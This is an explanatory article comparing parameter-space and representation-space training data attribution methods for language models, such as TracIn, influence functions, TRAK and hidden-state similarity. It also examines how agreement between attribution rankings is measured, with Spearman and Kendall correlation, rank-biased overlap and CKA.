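# Do parameter-space and representation-space data attribution agree, and how can attribution be validated without ground truth?

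## What do attribution scores claim, and how are they computed?

Training data attribution is the task of tracing a machine learning model's output back to the data the model learned from. For a language model, an attribution method takes a piece of generated text and scores each training document for its contribution to that text. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled examples, choose training data, look for the source of a factual answer and debug unwanted behaviour.

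Most attribution methods belong to one of two families. Parameter-space methods use gradients, which are vectors showing how a model's error on a text would change if each weight changed slightly. Representation-space methods use activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text, or vectors from a separate embedding model. Representation-space methods need much less compute, so it matters whether they pick out the same documents as parameter-space methods.

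*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) splits any attribution problem into three choices: which model behaviour to explain, which units of training data to credit, and how to measure influence. The behaviour here is the query, a model output, usually a prompt with its response. The units are documents, although some methods score single tokens or whole datasets. Sorting the documents by score gives a ranking, and people mostly look at the top of it.

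The quantity to explain is generally the loss on the query, which is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the response given the prompt. A more likely response has a lower loss.

### Three readings of a high score

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" with "George Eliot", and an attribution method ranks some document highest. The high rank could be a causal claim that the model would have given the answer a different probability if the document had not been in the training data. It could also mean that the document resembles the question and answer in wording, topic or form, or that it states that George Eliot wrote the novel.

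A training document can easily satisfy one of these readings but not another. An encyclopedia entry on the novel states the fact, but if the training data contain hundreds of copies of it, deleting one would change almost nothing. A page of quiz questions about other authors resembles the query but does not contain the answer. It might still have a causal effect on the output, because it could train the model to answer such questions with just a name.

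Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a logistic regression to tell images of handwritten 1s from 7s and looked for the training images that affected its prediction on one particular 7. Many of the images whose removal would have improved the prediction were themselves 7s. Pixel similarity could not identify these 7s as harmful. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images is never negative either, and every 7 counted as support for every other 7.

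Whether a document states the fact needs a separate test. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library of the same name, provides a synthetic set of facts and measures how well a method retrieves documents that logically entail the query. The paper offers this as a proxy test for large models that can't be retrained many times. None of the standard formulas below checks for entailment, so a document that states the fact scores high only if it also has a suitable gradient, a nearby vector or matching words.

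### The leave-one-out effect

The causal reading has an exact definition. Let $\theta$ be the weights after training on all $n$ documents, and $\theta_{-z}$ the weights after the same training without document $z$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on a query $q$ is the difference in loss:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q)=\ell(q;\theta_{-z})-\ell(q;\theta)$$

A positive value means that removing $z$ raises the loss, so $z$ had helped. Computing this value for every document takes $n$ extra training runs, and random variation between runs can be larger than the effect of one document. Attribution methods therefore use an existing model to estimate the effect or a related quantity. Quirke and colleagues point out that these methods also assume that the effect of removing a set of documents is roughly the sum of the individual effects. This assumption fails for the hundreds of copies of the encyclopedia entry,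 because removing any one copy has an effect near zero, while removing all of them might leave the model unable to give the answer.

### Gradient dot products

The simplest parameter-space score leaves removal aside. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a method called TracIn, which credits a document with the fall in the query's loss at each training step that used it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, stress the contrast with earlier work: TracIn holds the training set fixed and follows the weights through time. In its ideal form, with one document $z_t$ per training step $t$, the score is

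$$\mathrm{TracInIdeal}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(q;\theta_t)-\ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

The scores of all documents add up to the total fall in the query's loss from the start to the end of training. Near-copies therefore share the credit even where deleting any one of them would have no effect, which is one reason Pruthi and colleagues prefer this method to leave-one-out. But computing the scores requires having the query before training begins.

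Two approximations remove that requirement. If a training step is small, the change in the query's loss is close to the query's gradient times the change in the weights. Under plain stochastic gradient descent the weights change by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. Putting these together gives

$$\ell(q;\theta_t)-\ell(q;\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

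The right-hand side is the gradient dot product, scaled by the learning rate. When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step on the document also lowers the loss on the query. In a digit classifier with 240,000 weights, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual change in loss per step.

The other approximation replaces the full training history with $k$ checkpoints, copies of the weights saved along the way:

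$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

With a single checkpoint, this becomes GradDot, the version many studies of language models use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoint also matters. Late in training, the loss flattens and gradients shrink. In the digit experiments, a mid-training checkpoint matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did, but for many open-weight models outsiders have only the last checkpoint.

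TracIn needs the loss function, the checkpoints and a gradient for each document at each checkpoint. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Storing the raw gradients of a model with a billion weights for a million documents would also mean keeping $10^{15}$ numbers per checkpoint.

The formula also gives a score to documents that were never in the training set. Pruthi and colleagues interpret this score as the influence the document would have had if the model had been trained on it at each checkpoint. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model was trained on the document.

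Some variants adjust the gradients before multiplying them. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that some outlying documents have very large gradients, which leads to overestimates of their influence. Dividing each gradient by its length turns the dot product into a cosine and removes the effect of gradient length. Another variant rescales gradients the way Adam does, because the derivation above assumes plain gradient descent, while language models are commonly trained with Adam.

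### Influence functions and curvature

Influence functions return to removal and try to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang, who brought them from robust statistics into deep learning, start by giving document $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective:

$$\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i;\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

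The optimal weights then shift at the rate $d\theta_\epsilon/d\epsilon=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The chain rule carries the shift over to the query:

$$\ell(q;\theta_{-z})-\ell(q;\theta)\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

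Without $H^{-1}$, this would again be a gradient dot product. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of $z$. Where the loss curves steeply, one document can change the weights only a little, because a larger change would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data.

Dividing by curvature can reverse a ranking, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose the query's gradient is $(1,2)$, document A's is $(3,-1)$ and document B's is $(1,1)$. The dot products are 1 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks first. If the curvature is 1 along the first weight and 10 along the second, dividing each term of the dot product by the corresponding curvature gives 2.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so A ranks first.

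The direct calculation takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations for a model with $p$ weights, which is too many for a language model. Koh and Liang avoid building the matrix by solving iteratively for the product of $H^{-1}$ and the query's gradient. They then take the dot product of the result with each document's gradient. For a logistic regression that classifies digits, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining. The iterative solver is still slow for large networks because it often takes thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

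The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the weights. Large networks have many equally good settings, and developers usually stop training before convergence, so it is unclear what the scores mean for these models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which applies the method to models of up to 52 billion parameters, therefore replaces $H$ with $G+\lambda I$. The Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$ estimates curvature by treating the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their current values, so the estimated curvature is never negative. The damping constant $\lambda$ keeps the matrix invertible.

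After this change, the score approximates the effect of a smaller intervention than leave-one-out. Optimisation starts from the trained weights, with $z$ given slightly more weight in the loss and a penalty on large changes to the weights or to the outputs on the training data. The result is called the proximal Bregman response function. Grosse and colleagues check their estimates against it, but leave open how well it captures the effects of training that people want to know about.

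Even $G$ has $p$ rows and $p$ columns. A method with the long name of eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC, makes it manageable through several simplifications. Grosse and colleagues apply it only to the weights of the transformer's multilayer perceptron layers and leave out attention. They treat the layers as independent of each other, so each layer $l$ has its own block of curvature. Within a layer, the gradient is a product of the activations coming in and the error signal coming back, and the block becomes approximately

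$$G_l\approx A_{l-1}\otimes S_l$$

where $A_{l-1}$ holds the average products of the incoming activations with one another, $S_l$ does the same for the error signals, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix out of two small ones. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about 280 trillion entries and the two factors together have about 34 million. Inverting the small factors is enough to invert the block.

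That much is plain K-FAC. The eigenvalue correction takes the eigenvectors of the two factors as axes, collects them in a matrix $Q$, and measures afresh how strongly gradients vary along each axis. These variances form a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, so that for any gradient $v$

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v\approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top v$$

Inverting a diagonal matrix takes only division. Finding the eigenvectors is the slow part, but it happens only once per model, and every query reuses the result. Grosse and colleagues report that this method is about as accurate as the iterative solver and orders of magnitude faster.

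The method still needs a gradient for every candidate document. To reduce this computation, Grosse and colleagues processed dozens of queries together and, for some searches, first filtered the corpus with TF-IDF, a word-matching score. This filter may exclude a document that shares few words with the query, even if its influence is large.

### Random projection

TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, shrinks the gradients instead. Deng and colleagues class it as a variant of the influence function and set out its steps. TRAK scores a different quantity from the loss, the margin $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct output (for a text, the margins of its tokens added up). It computes the gradient of this margin for each document and multiplies it by a random matrix, which leaves a vector $\phi_i$ of only $k$ numbers. Stacking these vectors as the rows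 of a matrix $\Phi$ gives a small substitute for the Hessian, $\Phi^\top\Phi$, with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. The score is

$$\mathrm{TRAK}(z_i,q)=\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Since $p_i$ is the model's probability for the correct output on document $z_i$, the last factor shrinks the scores of documents that the model already predicts well. TRAK then averages over several models, which can be checkpoints or separate training runs on subsets of the data, to smooth out chance differences. In the largest language model experiment that Deng and colleagues list for TRAK itself, the model had 300 million weights, $k$ was 4,000 and the average covered ten models.

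Random projection approximately preserves dot products between gradients. There is less reason to expect it to preserve the curvature correction, because projecting the Hessian discards any part of its action outside the random subspace.

Later methods combine these parts. LoGra projects each layer's activations and error signals separately, which avoids handling the full gradient. TrackStar projects gradients, corrects them for curvature and scales them to unit length. MAGIC and SOURCE are among the most computationally demanding methods. MAGIC backpropagates the query's loss through the entire training run, and SOURCE approximates this over a few segments of the run. Both need intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can apply them to models such as Llama and Qwen only for fine-tuning runs they control. Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full backpropagation through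 training that time and hardware allow.

### Hidden states and embeddings

Representation-space methods skip the backward pass. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, give the standard definitions. Let $h_t(z)$ be the activation vector at token $t$ in the final layer when the model processes document $z$, and $T$ the last token. Hidden-state similarity, or RepSim, compares last tokens:

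$$\mathrm{RepSim}(z,q)=h_T(z)\cdot h_T(q)$$

Some implementations use cosine similarity. The score uses the last token's hidden state, $h_T$, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position can draw on the whole text. A mean-pooled score replaces $h_T$ with the average over all tokens, $\bar h(z)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t(z)$, so that the score doesn't depend on a single position.

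Schoenegger and Roth use two external embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a text into a vector suited to search by meaning. The model under study takes no part in the comparison, so two language models that gave the same response to the same prompt would get identical rankings, even if one of them had never seen the documents. Such a score can support the claim of resemblance, but it supports the causal claim only if we assume that similar documents are the influential ones.

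Hidden-state similarity depends on the model, but it involves no loss or weight update, so it doesn't represent how a document would change the weights. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes these representations as heuristic choices not tailored to attribution.

The method requires one forward pass per document and stores a vector as wide as the model's hidden layer. For the half-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues test, this means storing 896 numbers per document, compared with 18,432 for LoGra's projected gradients in its larger setting.

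### BM25

Comparisons of the two families often include a third kind of score that uses no neural network at all. BM25 is a ranking formula from text search:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(z,q)=\sum_{w\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,z)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,z)+k_1\big(1-b+b\,|z|/L\big)}$$

Here $f(w,z)$ counts how often the query's word $w$ occurs in the document, $\mathrm{IDF}(w)$ gives rare words more weight, $|z|$ is the document's length, and $L$ is the average length. The constant $k_1$ limits how much repeating a word can raise the score, and $b$ controls how strongly long documents are penalized. BM25 needs only a word index, so it serves as a minimum baseline. If a method that needs more compute returns the same documents as BM25, shared vocabulary would have been enough to find them.

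BM25 is a lexical method, not a representation-space method, because it uses neither activations nor learned embeddings. Papers differ on this classification, though. Sun and colleagues count TF-IDF and word-sequence features as representation-based, while Schoenegger and Roth keep lexical overlap separate. Schoenegger and Roth also use BM25 indirectly, scoring each text against the training documents and comparing the resulting lists of scores, so two texts count as similar when they match the same documents.

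| Method | Inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | Checkpoints, learning rates, document gradients | A forward and a backward pass per document and checkpoint |
| Influence function, exact | Final weights, gradients, full Hessian | About $np^2+p^3$ operations |
| EK-FAC | Final weights, activation and error statistics per layer | One curvature fit per model, then a gradient per document |
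| TRAK | Gradients from several models | A forward and a backward pass per document and model, and one $k\times k$ inversion per model |
| RepSim, mean pooling | Final weights | A forward pass per document |
| External embeddings | Text and a separate embedding model | A pass through the embedding model per document |
| BM25 | Text | A word index |

### Hybrids

A few methods combine parameter-space and representation-space attribution. Representer point selection, a baseline in the TracIn experiments, multiplies the similarity of two examples' last-layer activations by a weight derived from the training example's loss gradient. The weight measures how strongly the training example influenced the model.

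Sun and colleagues propose AirRep, which computes attribution scores from text representations but learns those representations from retraining results. They fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out examples after each run. They then trained a text encoder so that, for any two subsets, the one that had led to the lower loss on a held-out example would get the higher score for that example. The trained encoder represents each text as 384 numbers and runs nearly two orders of magnitude faster than gradient methods, but the 10,000 fine-tuning runs must be done first.

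### Signed and absolute scores

The size of an attribution score can indicate how much a document matters, and its sign can indicate whether the document pushed the model towards the output or away from it. Pruthi and colleagues call documents that lower the query's loss proponents and those that raise it opponents. Other authors call them helpful and harmful.

Attribution methods use conflicting sign conventions. In TracIn, helpful documents, called proponents, have positive scores. Koh and Liang's score is the change in loss from adding weight to a document, so its formula has a leading minus sign and helpful documents have negative scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) reverses Koh and Liang's sign, so removing a document with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

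Studies rank documents by either signed or absolute score, and this choice is harder for a reader to correct for than a flipped sign because it changes which documents rank highest. For example, if three documents score 5, 1 and −4, where positive means helpful, a signed ranking puts the most helpful documents first (5 and 1). An absolute ranking puts the most influential documents first (5 and −4), including one that worked against the output.

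This affects any comparison between the families, since similarity has no counterpart to harm. A negative cosine between two hidden states means that the vectors point in opposing directions, not that training on the document would raise the query's loss. Ranking gradient scores by absolute value therefore brings in opponents, which there is no particular reason to expect a similarity method to find. Schoenegger and Roth describe both the absolute and the signed ranking, and the reason they give for their own choice supports the signed one. They argue that similar documents are more likely to lower the loss than unrelated ones, so the most helpful documents are the natural counterpart to the most similar.

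## How is agreement between two attribution rankings measured?

Researchers compare attribution rankings with several measures, and these can give very different answers about the same two rankings. Suppose a gradient method and hidden-state similarity each rank six documents for one query:

| Document | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by gradient method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
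| Rank by hidden-state similarity | 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Both methods rank A and B in the top two, but in opposite order. They also rank the other four documents in opposite order.

### Correlation over the whole ranking

Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, uses the difference $\delta_i$ between the two ranks of each document. With $n$ documents and no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i\delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

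The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In the example, the squared differences add up to 22, so $\rho=1-132/210=0.37$.

Kendall's correlation, $\tau$, uses pairs of documents instead. A pair is concordant if both methods put the same document first, and discordant otherwise. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

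Six documents make 15 pairs. The methods give opposite orders for A and B and for all six pairs among C, D, E and F, so 7 pairs are discordant and 8 are concordant. Kendall's correlation is therefore (8 − 7)/15, or about 0.07.

Pairwise agreement is the share of concordant pairs, here 8/15 or 53%. It is Kendall's correlation $\tau$ rescaled to $(1+\tau)/2$, so unrelated rankings average 50%.

Spearman's value is higher because each of the eight concordant pairs consists of A or B and one of the last four documents, and many of those pairs are far apart in the ranking. Kendall's correlation ignores distance, so a disagreement about two neighbours counts as much as one about documents at opposite ends of the ranking.

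Neither correlation gives extra weight to the top of the ranking, which matters a lot in a large corpus. If two rankings of 100,000 documents have the same top 100 in the same order but are unrelated below that, Spearman's correlation is 0.003 on average and Kendall's is 0.002. If two rankings are identical except that the first hundred documents in one are swapped with the second hundred, their top 100 lists have no documents in common, yet Spearman's correlation is above 0.9999999.

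Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) rejected Spearman's correlation partly for this reason when they compared influence functions with BM25 in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*. They also wanted to compare lists that contain different documents, which the correlation does not allow. But a measure that covers the whole ranking is more useful than one that covers only the top for deciding which half of a corpus to discard.

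### Overlap at the top

The overlap at depth $d$ is the share of one method's top $d$ documents that are also in the other's top $d$. In the example, it is 0% at depth 1, 100% at depth 2, 67% at depth 3, 50% at depth 4 and 80% at depth 5. It has to be 100% at depth 6, because both lists then contain all six documents. Two methods can therefore seem to agree completely or not at all, depending on the depth.

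Overlap ignores the order within the top $d$ and everything below it. If one method's best document comes 101st in the other ranking, it counts as a miss at depth 100, just as if it had come last. Anders and colleagues also use unequal depths to catch such near misses. For example, they count how many of one method's top 100 fall within the other's top 1,000. At unequal depths, the result can depend on which method supplies the top 100.

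Overlap also has a chance level, so an overlap figure means little unless we know how many documents the methods ranked. If two rankings of $N$ documents are unrelated, a document in the top $d$ of one has a $d/N$ probability of being in the top $d$ of the other. For 100,000 documents and a depth of 100, that is 0.1%, or an average of one shared document in every ten queries. The 11% overlap that Anders and colleagues report for one model is 110 times that level, even though the methods disagree about most of the top 100. With 1,000 documents, the number Schoenegger and Roth use, the chance level at depth 100 is already 10%.

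Rank-biased overlap (RBO) avoids choosing a single depth. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed it for lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common, such as the results of two search engines. It averages the overlap $A_d$ over all depths and gives shallow depths more weight:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}A_d\,p^d$$

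The persistence $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weights fall. With $p=0.5$, half of the weight is on the top document. If we keep the overlap at 100% below sixth place, the six-document example scores 0.42. With $p=0.9$, the same rankings score 0.82, mostly because more than half of the weight is now below sixth place. The persistence therefore has to suit the length of the list, so that positions past its end don't dominate the score.

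Anders and colleagues set $p=0.99$ in RBO to focus on the top 100 documents. Depths 1 to 100 then carry 63% of the weight, and the top 100 documents also count towards the overlap at greater depths. For two unrelated rankings of $N$ documents, RBO averages about $1/((1-p)N)$ when $N$ is large. At $p=0.99$ this is 0.001 for 100,000 documents and 0.1 for 1,000.

Ties complicate all these measures. BM25 gives a score of exactly zero to every document that shares no word with the query, so a large part of its ranking may have no real order. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found ties in 72% of the web-search rankings they examined, which came from evaluations held between 2009 and 2014. Sorting tied documents by their ID raises RBO artificially, because it puts them in the same order in both lists. Breaking ties at random adds noise. Corsi and Urbano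 give a formula for the average RBO over all possible tie-breaks, for use when one ranking is the reference. They give another that corrects for the information lost to ties, which suits comparing two attribution methods when neither is the reference. Kendall's correlation has similar variants.

Rankings also discard the sizes of the scores. If one document scores ten times as high as any other and the rest are nearly equal, small errors could determine almost the whole order below first place. Two methods might then have a low rank correlation even though both give the same document by far the highest score.

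### Comparing document vectors with CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the document vectors, such as gradients or hidden states, that each method uses to compute its scores. For each method, we put the inner product of every pair of document vectors in a square table, $K$ for one method and $L$ for the other. The two methods' vectors can have different dimensions, since both tables have one row and one column per document.

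The next step, centring, subtracts each row's mean and each column's mean and adds back the overall mean. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ are the centred tables,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}$$

Centred alignment is the cosine similarity of the two methods' tables of document similarities after centring. It is high when the pairs of documents that are unusually similar under one method are also unusually similar under the other. Because of the centring, adding a constant to every similarity does not change the result. In a two-cluster example in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), the uncentred measure falls to 0.71 when the clusters are equal in size, while the centred one stays at 1.

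CKA compares the similarities between documents under each method and doesn't rank documents for a query, so high CKA doesn't guarantee similar rankings. Centring removes each document's average similarity to the others, but raw attribution scores include it, so a document that is similar to everything can rank high under only one method even when CKA is high. Large entries in the centred similarity matrices also dominate CKA, while a rank correlation counts every document equally. When Schoenegger and Roth clustered attribution methods by CKA and again by Spearman's correlation, the two groupings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05).

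Rotating all the vectors or multiplying them by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, but other linear transformations can change it. The curvature correction in an influence function can therefore affect CKA. Schoenegger and Roth's comparison is not quite right, however, because they multiply every document's gradient by the inverse Hessian before taking inner products. This applies the correction twice, whereas the influence score they use for ranking applies it once.

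The usual CKA formula also gives scores that are too high when vectors have many more entries than there are documents. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a 1,024-by-1,024 random matrix with other random matrices with up to 250,000 columns. The matrices were unrelated, yet uncorrected CKA depended strongly on the number of columns. A debiased version correctly stayed near zero.

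Attribution studies can easily fall into this range. With 1,000 documents, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and gradients of ten million, an approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives a CKA of about 0.90 for random vectors. Real hidden states and gradients vary mainly along far fewer directions, so the bias is probably much smaller in practice. Schoenegger and Roth give the uncorrected formula. The bias can only raise values, so their high values are more doubtful than their low ones. Shuffling the order of the documents for one method and recomputing CKA would show how much of a high value is due to chance.

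Debiasing does not solve every sampling problem. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that when a study samples both inputs and features, a popular CKA estimator can be arbitrarily low even for perfectly aligned representations. This could affect attribution studies that keep only some of the gradient's entries. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a related distance for datasets with few samples.

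### What cross-method predictability measures

Schoenegger and Roth add a test of their own, because they think two methods might rank the whole corpus differently but still agree on which of two documents matters more. For each query they draw 2,000 random pairs of documents, $a$ and $b$. They take the difference between the first method's scores for $a$ and $b$, and standardise these differences to mean zero and unit variance. The result, $\tilde x$, is the only input to a logistic regression that predicts whether the second method ranks $a$ above $b$:

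$$P(\text{second method ranks } a \text{ above } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\tilde x}}$$

They fit the weight $w$ separately for each query on 80% of the pairs and measure accuracy on the remaining 20%. Cross-method predictability is this accuracy averaged over queries.

The definitions imply a close link with Kendall's correlation. What follows is a derivation from them, not a claim that Schoenegger and Roth make.

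The regression has no intercept, so its prediction depends only on the signs of $w$ and $\tilde x$. If $w$ is positive, it predicts that the second method will order each pair as the first does, and its accuracy is the pairwise agreement, $(1+\tau)/2$. If $w$ is negative, it predicts the opposite order every time, and its accuracy is $(1-\tau)/2$. Fitting normally gives $w$ the sign that works better, so for a single query with accuracy $a$,

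$$a\approx\frac{1+|\tau|}{2},\qquad\text{or}\qquad|\tau|\approx 2a-1$$

The test therefore measures the strength of the correlation but not its direction, so two methods that rank all documents in opposite order would score 100%.

High mean accuracy with a near-zero mean correlation suggests that correlations of opposite sign are cancelling out across queries. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.6 for half of the queries and −0.6 for the other half, the mean correlation is zero, but accuracy is 80% on every query. If $\tau$ were close to zero for each query, accuracy would be close to 50%.

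The relation is only approximate. Subtracting the mean difference moves the regression's cut-off slightly away from equal scores, which may matter if a few documents have huge scores. Ties also break the relation, since the test counts a tie as a win for $b$. The fit also gives more influence to pairs with large score differences, so its sign can be wrong when $\tau$ is small. With 400 held-out pairs, the chance error in one query's accuracy is small, about 2.5 percentage points, and largely averages out across queries.

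A Spearman correlation of zero constrains accuracy slightly less than a Kendall correlation of zero does. In a long ranking, $\rho$ can be zero while $\tau$ is as high as one third, which corresponds to an accuracy of 67%. An accuracy well above 67% can't come from queries that each have a Spearman correlation of zero.

Schoenegger and Roth compare gradient similarity with influence functions and report negligible rank correlation but high predictability. They take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full ranking. However, they draw the pairs at random from all the documents, so pairwise agreement reflects the full ranking just as Kendall's correlation does. For any one query, pairwise agreement cannot be high while Kendall's correlation is negligible.

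The minus sign in the influence formula printed in the paper would reverse the ranking for every query. That alone should make the mean correlation strongly negative, so it would not explain a negligible one. For the mean to be negligible, the direction would have to vary between queries, or between the tasks and models also included in the average.

If the sign of $w$ does vary between queries, high predictability is weak support for replacing a compute-intensive method with a lighter one. For each query, a user would first have to run the compute-intensive method on some documents to find out whether to read the lighter method's ranking from the top or from the bottom. The share of queries with a negative $w$, or the average of $|\tau|$ alongside the average of $\tau$, would show whether the sign varies.

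## Do parameter-space and representation-space methods rank the same documents highly?

Current evidence suggests that parameter-space and representation-space methods mostly do not rank the same documents highly. Researchers who have run both on the same queries find that gradient scores agree only weakly with hidden-state or embedding similarity. One 2026 paper reports significant agreement, but it compares gradients with BM25, a lexical method.

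### Early comparisons on classifiers

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for two classification tasks: telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The similarity methods compared activations from the layer before the output, using distance, dot product or cosine. The gradient methods were influence functions, gradient dot products, versions of both that ignore vector length, and representer points. Each method ranked the same 500 training examples for each of 100 test examples.

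The similarity and gradient rankings had only a modest Spearman correlation. The gradient methods agreed with each other much more. Influence functions ranked the examples much as gradient dot products did, so the curvature correction hardly changed the order. Using only the last linear layer gave nearly the same order as using the top five layers. Rankings from Sentence-BERT, a separate embedding model, correlated very weakly with those from all the other methods.

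Pezeshkpour and colleagues also removed each method's top-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how far the probability of its original prediction fell. On the film reviews, removing 500 of 6,920 examples lowered it by 0.54 for both the best similarity method and the best gradient method, against 0.02 for random removal. On the sentence task, the result depended on how many examples they removed. When they removed 500 of 10,000, the gradient dot product produced the largest fall, 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the best similarity method. When they removed 50, the similarity methods produced falls of 0.09 to 0.11, the gradient methods at most 0.07, and random removal 0.04. Methods whose rankings agree only modestly can therefore perform equally well on a practical test, but they don't always.

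Whether a method takes vector length into account mattered about as much as its family. In another test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used training examples as queries and checked whether each method ranked the identical example first. On the film reviews, hidden-state cosine succeeded every time and gradient cosine succeeded 96% of the time, while the dot-product versions of both methods succeeded less than 1% of the time. The gradient dot-product methods failed because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked at the top for any query.

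Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, had already seen this effect on images, text and tables. They checked how often the top-ranked training example belonged to the class that the model predicted for the query:

| Method | Top example in the predicted class |
|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 99.6% |
| Hidden-state cosine, last layer | 88.8% |
| Gradient dot product | 70.1% |
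| Hidden-state dot product, last layer | 57.9% |
| Influence function | 37.2% |

These figures set a minimum for how much the methods disagree, which Hanawa and colleagues did not measure. Two methods that rank the same example first are either both right or both wrong about its class. Gradient cosine and influence functions must therefore have ranked different examples first for at least 62% of queries on average, although both are parameter-space methods.

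For a linear classifier, the cosine between two examples' gradients is the cosine between their inputs multiplied by the cosine between their prediction errors. In this simple case, parameter-space and representation-space similarity differ only by the error cosine.

### Twelve methods on fine-tuned language models

Schoenegger and Roth extend the comparison to models that generate text. Their twelve methods fall into four groups:

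| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Raw, scaled to unit length, rescaled as Adam does, multiplied by an inverse Hessian |
| Internal states | RepSim, mean pooling, a summary of attention patterns |
| External embeddings | Qwen3-Embedding-8B, llama-embed-nemotron-8b |
| Lexical | BM25, TF-IDF, Jaccard similarity (the share of words in common) |

They fine-tuned seven base models from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on each of five datasets: general instructions, mathematics and coding problems, reading comprehension, and fact tracing. For each of the 35 fine-tuned models, they compared the methods on 1,000 random documents from its fine-tuning dataset.

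All the fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, in this case in the attention layers. Schoenegger and Roth warn that the results may change if the gradients cover other weights.

The correlation between gradient and embedding rankings was negligible, considerably lower than the modest correlation Pezeshkpour and colleagues found between similarity and gradient methods on BERT. Rank-biased overlap, which emphasizes the top of the ranking, was also low between the two groups, so they probably don't agree strongly on the highest-ranked documents either.

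Cross-method predictability measures how accurately one method's scores predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right about half the time (0.5). The results showed a similar division between groups of methods. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods from the same group. Across groups, it exceeded 0.65 only when lexical methods were paired with embeddings.

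Methods in the same group did not always agree either. On general instructions, the Adam-rescaled gradients predicted the Hessian-based order with an accuracy of only 0.56, which is 11 to 20 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. The two embedding models were the only group whose members clearly agreed with each other by Spearman's correlation, Kendall's correlation and rank-biased overlap.

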